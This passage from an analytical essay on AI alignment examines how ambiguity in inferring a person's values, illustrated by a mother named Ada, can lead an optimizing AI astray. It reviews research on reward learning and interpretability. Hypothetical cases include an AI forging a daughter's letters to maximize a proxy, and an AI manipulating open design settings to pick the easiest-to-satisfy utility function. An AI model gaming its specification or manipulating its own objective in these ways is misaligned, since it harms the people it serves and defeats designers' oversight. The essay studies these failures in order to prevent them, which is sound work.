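Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the robot's goal ends up at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase something in its goal, and raise its score.

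This needn't be a disaster, since the floor might be tolerable. The second theorem shows that disaster is possible if, roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. In that case, the robot eventually pushes the human's utility below any given level, however low, provided that some attribute missing from the robot's goal has a low enough floor. This holds for every incomplete goal, however well chosen.

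Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that optimizes only revenue and engagement ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. As it runs, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls.

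The second theorem doesn't apply directly to Ada, because it assumes a human who values every attribute, and each interpretation of her includes only one. But the reasoning behind the first theorem carries over. An AI that maximizes signs will let the girl's abilities and feelings fall as far as they can if this frees even a little effort for forging letters. The loss of flourishing then depends on how bad a girl's life can get, and hardly at all on how similar the two interpretations looked beforehand.

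Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. If the robot can keep every missing attribute constant, any gain in its score is a real gain for the human. Alternatively, the human can keep updating the robot's goal to name whatever currently matters most at the margin. This works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the human to react. Without the assumption that the robot wastes nothing, the best worst-case policy is to switch it off at once.

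The first remedy suits Ada's case, because the designers have a list of what might matter to her. If the AI maximizes one interpretation's score but must keep the other two scores at 40 or above, it chooses E, whichever interpretation it maximizes. The second remedy is harder to use, because Ada would have to say what matters most at the margin, and that is indeterminate.

### Measuring the loss in reward learning

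In reward learning, a system infers a reward function from someone's choices or ratings. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) points out that several functions often fit equally well, even with unlimited data. It evaluates this ambiguity by its effect on the task the reward will be used for.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn that idea into a number. Let 𝓡 be the set of rewards that fit the data, and let *L*(*r*, *x*) be the loss from choosing *x* if *r* is the true reward. Their measure is the loss that even the most cautious choice might suffer:

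min over *x* of [max over *r* in 𝓡 of *L*(*r*, *x*)].

If we use Ada's three interpretations as the set and regret as the loss, the measure is 0 when the AI can choose only between A and E. With all five options it is 40, which is E's largest regret. So the same indeterminacy can be harmless for a weak AI and serious for a strong one. Lazzati and Metelli add that most existing methods pick one reward arbitrarily from the set and treat it as correct, without estimating how wrong it might be. For Ada, picking this way could lead to a regret as high as 100.

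They also find that if the system has to output a reward function, the most cautious one may not be any of the candidates, much as the centre of a triangle isn't one of its corners. This gives some support to a compromise that matches no interpretation of Ada, but they too assume that one of the candidates is correct.

These sets can be large because, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour alone determines a reward only up to a "potential". A potential assigns a number to each situation. We can then add to the reward a bonus for moving to a situation with a higher number and a matching penalty for moving back. These cancel over a round trip, so the person behaves the same way with or without them.

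Suppose one reward function gives Ada 10 for phoning the school, 5 for opening a letter from her daughter and 0 for putting it away. Another gives her 10, 25 and −20 for the same actions. As long as she puts away every letter she opens, each letter is worth 5 on both functions, so they predict the same behaviour. Now suppose an AI sends her messages that she never has to put away. On the second function, each message is worth 25, so the AI should send messages instead of getting her to phone the school.

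*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result, but it assumes a fixed starting point and fixed rules about what leads to what, and a powerful AI could change these. It also shows that the reward can take any values on paths that the person has no chance of taking. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), where one player's reward has to be inferred from how that player responds to another, the error bound grows as the least likely action becomes rarer. Behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how a person values outcomes that they would almost never bring about.

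Researchers who only want to predict behaviour can tolerate an indeterminate target. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* accepts a reward that leads to nearly the same responses as the true one. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds a normalization condition that picks one reward from each group of equivalent ones. In its model, one reward that always fits the person's behaviour is the logarithm of the probability that they take each action. This would be a strange goal for an AI because it rewards whatever the person usually does, including bad habits.

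Ku's procedure can examine the brain as well as behaviour, so it should leave fewer ties between interpretations. But these results show that a tie can be harmless in one environment and harmful in another, and that is still true of any ties that remain after examining the brain.

### How many explanations fit a small network

Artificial neural networks are a closer comparison, because researchers can inspect every connection in them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logic problems and counted the explanations that passed the usual tests. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

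They first looked for parts of the network that could do the whole job alone, and found 85. They then assigned logic gates to the neurons in each part, using much the same matching condition as Ku's. On average, about 536 assignments per part met this condition, or more than 45,000 in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

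Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. The first kind never found just one explanation for a network, and the second did so less than 2 percent of the time. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't leave only one either. Training a network on several logic problems at once reduced the number, but there was no clear further drop beyond four problems.

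Most of these explanations would probably make no difference to an AI's goal. "One or the other, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" give the same answer for every input. They differ only in their intermediate steps, which would affect a utility function only if the procedure treated one of those steps as a desire. The experiment therefore counts the explanations without measuring the loss that the ambiguity would cause. It also leaves out a kind of tie that matters a great deal here, because Méloux and colleagues treated two explanations as the same if they differed only by swapping 0 and 1. That is sensible for a logic gate, but when a variable represents value, the swap turns wanting something into dreading it.

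The count also depends on what kinds of translation we allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if the translation can be as complicated as we like, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. Besides some technical conditions, the proof assumes that every layer keeps all the information about the input, that for every output, each layer has a state that produces it, and that the network has enough parts in the right order.

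Sutter and colleagues tested this on language models that had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a complicated enough translation, an algorithm for the task matched untrained models with random weights almost perfectly. When the translation was simple and linear, they found a close match only in a fully trained model. They stress that the theorem shows only that a perfect translation exists. That translation may not work on new inputs, and it may be impossible to learn from limited data.

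Restricting the translation to linear maps helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) made a language model falsely appear to choose between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject was a man or a woman. They combined a pattern of activity that distinguishes men from women with an unrelated pattern that controls the verb, and changing the combined pattern changed the verb.

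They found the same problem with a hypothesis other researchers had taken seriously about how a model carries the one when adding two-digit numbers. When they removed the activity that seemed to do the carrying, accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, so the activity apparently wasn't necessary, though they caution that models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. An experimenter could make a similar mistake with Ada. One pattern in her brain might register that a letter has arrived, and another might drive her to help her daughter. If the experimenter stimulated a blend of the two, they could conclude that she acts for the sake of letters.

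None of this shows how many interpretations of a human brain would be equally good. The networks Méloux and colleagues studied were tiny, and each did a few simple tasks, whereas a brain uses the same cells for thousands. Ku's other desiderata would also rule out some interpretations that pass the matching test. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

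A match between a brain and an algorithm is still weak evidence unless something limits the translation between them. Ku's demand for compression might do this, but only if the translation's length counts as well as the algorithm's. Otherwise, a short decision algorithm could win only because a very long translation made it match the brain.

### Reasons to think the danger is small

Lewis expected the constraints on interpretation to leave ordinary people with only mild indeterminacy. If he was right, the signs interpretation of Ada would never have been admissible, and the equally good interpretations that remained might differ only in whether she cares about her daughter's next ten years or next twelve.

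The interpretations will also agree about many disasters. A fire that killed both Ada and her daughter would rank near the bottom on all three. An AI that maximizes any one of them never chooses an outcome if another available outcome is better on every interpretation. The danger comes only from outcomes that some interpretation favours, which is a much smaller set than everything that could go wrong.

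A more powerful AI can also find better compromises. E is a modest option because Ada's AI has only five options. A more powerful AI might find a school that is both demanding and happy, so that the girl writes cheerful letters because her life is going well. Flourishing, contentment and good news usually go together, so there may be many ways to get plenty of all three.

Having many interpretations is a serious problem only when they compete for resources. The more they compete, the worse the best compromise is. Suppose that *n* interpretations each value a different attribute and, as in the recommendation system example, the squares of the attributes can't add up to more than 100. An AI that served only one interpretation could raise that interpretation's attribute to 10. If the AI treats them all equally, each gets 10/√*n*, which is about 5.8 for three interpretations and 1 for a hundred.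 If instead the attributes themselves can't add up to more than 10, each gets about 3.3 with three interpretations and 0.1 with a hundred. If the interpretations don't compete at all, each gets 10, however many there are.

This is a good argument for compromise, but it assumes that the AI is trying to find one. An AI that adopts a single interpretation will choose a joyless school over the happy one if the joyless school scores even slightly higher on that interpretation.

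### Reasons to think it is large

Admissible interpretations differ little about everyday cases because of how the procedure selects them. If two interpretations disagreed about something in Ada's ordinary life, her thoughts and behaviour would probably have counted against one of them. No such test applies to worlds that nobody has faced, so small differences about everyday cases are no evidence of small differences about extreme ones. Lewis was content to leave unfamiliar cases undecided, but an AI could choose to bring them about.

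Putnam's permutations would still be harmless there, but Ada's three interpretations have different truth conditions. In the world of the forged letters, "things are going well for her" is true on the signs interpretation and false on the other two.

Idealization can also turn a small difference between interpretations into a large one. Suppose that on two new interpretations, Ada cares about both her daughter's abilities and her happiness, but abilities get 51 percent of the weight on one and 49 percent on the other. Suppose also that on both, she believes in pursuing her deepest concerns wholeheartedly, so that each round of reflection squares the ratio between the two weights. After three rounds, the weights on abilities are about 58 and 42 percent. After seven, they are about 99.4 and 0.6 percent, and the two interpretations favour the demanding school (B) and the mood treatment (C),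 respectively. The size of the difference therefore also depends on when the designers decide to stop the reflection.

If Ada instead believes in balance, and each round halves the distance from an even split, the weights are within 0.01 percentage points of 50% after seven rounds. So whether idealization makes a tie better or worse depends on her own standards, which may also differ between interpretations.

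Paul Christiano's 2012 proposal simulates the whole person, and Ku worries that the simulated people might stagnate, go subtly mad in their strange surroundings, or gradually turn into somebody else. Ku's procedure instead filters out distortions. But such a filter would have accepted both versions of Ada, because each followed her own standard at every step.

The AI could also exploit ties that the designers left open. They might tell it to maximize whatever utility function the procedure returns, and let it choose settings that seem arbitrary, such as the programming language used to measure simplicity. If those settings resolve ten independent two-way ties, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible utility functions. Resolving each tie with a fair coin would select the function that is easiest to satisfy about one time in a thousand, but an AI that controls the settings can guarantee that outcome.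 The designers can prevent this by fixing every setting before the AI has any influence over the procedure, though the result may still be bad.

### Checking a brittle specification

Ku acknowledges the worry that, with such a precise specification, a small mistake in the philosophy could spoil everything built on it. Ku doesn't think relying on trusted people's judgement would solve this, because even the most virtuous people in history look badly flawed in hindsight. Ku instead proposes mostly philosophical checks.

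One check is to apply the theory of content to our own word "ought" and see whether its meaning matches the ethical theory inside the AI. Ideally, the AI's theory would also correct itself, so that an adequate starting version eventually becomes the right one. People should also make the AI show its reasoning, and judge that reasoning alongside its solutions to unrelated philosophical problems.

These checks are better at finding mistakes than at dealing with ties. If "ought" has several equally good interpretations, the AI's theory may match some of them and not others. Self-correction only fixes errors, and choosing one of several tied interpretations may not be an error. Good answers to other philosophical problems would show that the AI can reason, but an excellent reasoner could still have picked the signs interpretation.

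The most useful check seems to be for the designers to require the AI to list every admissible interpretation, the options on which these differ, and the rule it used to decide. They would then see the forged letters before Ada did. But this depends on the AI finding all the interpretations and reporting them honestly, and with 1,024 combinations the designers would need a good summary.

### Drawing the set too wide or too narrow

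All the rules take the set of admissible interpretations as given, but the designers may leave out an interpretation that belongs in it or include one that a forgotten constraint would have excluded. The table shows what each rule picks from Ada's five options after one such mistake. The AI has to choose a single option, and bargaining starts from A.

| Rule | Flourishing left out | Contentment left out | Signs let in | Non-interference let in |
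|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | C | B | E | A |
| Random draw | C or D | B or D | B, C or D | A, B, C or D |
| Nash bargaining | C | B | E | A |
| Maximin | C or E | E | E | A |
| Minimax regret | C or E | E | E | A |
| Sure gain over A | C or E | E | E | A |

Including the signs interpretation by mistake does no harm except under the random draw, which gives the letters a one-in-three chance of being chosen. Including non-interference by mistake means the girl gets no tutoring under most of the rules. Her life otherwise goes on as before, but if she had appendicitis, doing nothing would be disastrous. With averaging, the designers can limit the effect of a doubtful interpretation by giving it a small weight.

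Leaving out an interpretation is usually worse. If contentment is left out, averaging and bargaining choose the demanding school, which makes the girl less happy than if the AI had done nothing. Bargaining protects only the interpretations included in it. The cautious rules still choose E, but partly by luck, because the school scores low under the signs interpretation. If lotteries are allowed, maximin chooses the school with probability two-thirds and forged letters with probability one-third.

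If flourishing is left out, the cautious rules are no longer lucky either. C and E tie, and any sensible tie-break favours C because it is better for contentment and just as good for signs. The AI then medicates the girl, and her score for flourishing falls to 20.

Designers who use a cautious rule therefore have reason to include doubtful interpretations, as long as doing nothing is safe. With a random draw or Levi's standard, any interpretation they include might determine what the system does, so they have reason to leave doubtful ones out.

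Work on reward learning suggests that such mistakes are likely. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that no realistic model of how someone's wants lead to her actions will be free of errors. They ask whether a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They cite experiments in which wrong models led to large errors, which shrank as the models improved, and work by Freedman and colleagues showing that a mistake about which options someone had can be catastrophic. For example, if an observer thinks Ada turned down a tutor but she had never heard of one, the observer may reject every interpretation on which she would have wanted the tutor.

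Lazzati and Metelli's guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set, and their measure can improve as the set gets worse. Suppose the procedure never gets beyond sense data and returns only the signs interpretation. Every rule then chooses the forged letters, and the measured loss is 0 because the set contains no other interpretation. To catch the mistake, the designers would need a check that doesn't depend on the set, such as describing the letters to Ada and asking whether she wants them.
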